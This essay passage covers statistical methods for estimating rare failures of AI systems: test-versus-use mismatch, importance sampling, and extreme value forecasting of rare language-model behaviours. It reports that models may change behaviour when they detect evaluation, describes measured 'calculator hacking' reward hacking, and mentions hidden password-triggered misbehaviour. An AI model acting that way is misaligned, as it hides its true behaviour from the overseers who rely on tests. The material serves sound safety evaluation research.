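The number of crashes can rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times counted 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. According to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026), the fleet grew and crashes per mile fell.

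Waymo's record spans different versions of its software, because the mileage starts in 2020 and the company has released updates since then. If an update introduces a dangerous fault, the miles driven before it are not evidence that the fault is absent. The record also covers a limited range of conditions. Waymo notes that its five areas have no appreciable snowfall, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

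### Inputs that the tests leave out

So far, q has been the same in tests and in use. In general it depends on the inputs. Let f(x) be the chance that the system fails on input x, P(x) the share of tests with that input and U(x) its share of real use. The two failure rates are

$$q_{\text{test}} = \sum_x P(x) f(x), \qquad q_{\text{use}} = \sum_x U(x) f(x).$$

A failure-free test record limits the failure rate in testing, but not in use. If an environment class allows some inputs to occur in use but never in tests, it includes an environment where the system works on every input that can occur in tests and fails on all the others. The system then passes any number of tests, and its record is identical to that of a perfect system.

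If untested inputs make up 1% of real use, no number of failure-free trials can rule out a failure rate of 1% in use. If every input occurs in the tests, and none is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, then the failure rate in use, q_use, is at most k times the failure rate in the tests, q_test. Testers can therefore compensate for the mismatch by running k times as many trials. For k = 10 and a permitted failure rate of 0.001 in use, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

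An adversary can make k very large. Suppose a system fails on exactly one of a million inputs. Finding that input is the same problem as opening a lock with a million possible codes, so 60,000 different random tests miss it with probability 94%. The system fails on average once in a million uses if users choose inputs at random, but a user who knows the failing input can make it fail every time.

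A system can also behave differently in tests than in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that language models sometimes change their behaviour when they infer that they are being evaluated.

### Evidence about the design

Knowing how a system works can rule out some hidden failures without any trials. Littlewood and Strigini mention keeping a design simple, making only small changes to a trusted design, and building a structure to withstand more stress than it will meet. The last method relies on continuity, as when a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50. Software has no such continuity, so one unusual combination of inputs can make it fail.

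A developer's earlier successes are only modest evidence that its next product will meet the requirement. If n previous products all met it, and the observer initially knew nothing about the method's success rate, the next one will meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is only 92%. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

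A mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its specification. But the proof may contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave something out.

### Sampling from real use

If testers draw trials at random from real use, P and U are the same and the rule of three applies again. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability over n tasks drawn from the distribution it meets in practice. It leaves out agents whose memory or tools connect one task to the next, because their trials aren't independent.

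A new model has no record of use yet, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI test it on anonymised conversations with its predecessor. They remove everything after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next response. A second model then checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they measure how often the same kinds occur in the new model's real conversations.

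Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores it. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model, rather than from changes in what users asked. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the old model's rates would continue.

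Even a perfectly representative sample can miss very rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 100,000 conversations without the misbehaviour. At that rate, a billion conversations would include about 30,000 cases.

### Making rare failures more common

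Testers can estimate the rate of a rare failure in fewer trials by making the failure more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a language model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, then weight each of its answers by the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as probable as it is under the original. The original's rate of harmful answers is then 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. About 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version would be harmful, while 500 from the original would probably include none.

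Angell and colleagues report that this *importance sampling* needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They also found that one open model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always output the most probable next word, but to 74% of them at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

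*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar method to inputs by learning which ones are most likely to cause errors and testing those more often. For error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, its estimates have a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Direct sampling would need 100 million trials to reach the same precision at an error rate of 0.01%. Among models with more than 99.9% accuracy, the estimated error rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4, a difference that ordinary tests can miss.

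A third method divides a rare event into stages. If 10% of prompts reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second, and 10% of those reach a third, then 0.1% of all prompts reach the third. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their estimates varied considerably with the distribution of prompts, which they generated artificially, so they use them to compare models, not to predict how often failures will happen in real use.

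### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't happened in any test. For each query in a small test set, they estimate the probability that the model would produce a given harmful output, even if it never does. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

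The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values. The method assumes that for large n, each tenfold increase in the number of queries n multiplies ln(1/p) by the same factor, where p is the highest probability among those queries. If the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000, ln(1/p) has fallen by a third, so the forecast is about one in 460 among 10,000 queries and one in 60 among 100,000.

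Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind of misuse, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, because checking forecasts for billions of queries would have been too expensive. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends this approach by fine-tuning the model to make forecasts of its rare failures more accurate.

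Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. The method also needs near misses to extrapolate from. The lock with 1,000 codes has none, because a code with one wrong digit comes no closer to opening it than any other wrong code. Similarly, if a model misbehaves only when a query contains an exact password, queries without the password may give no warning.
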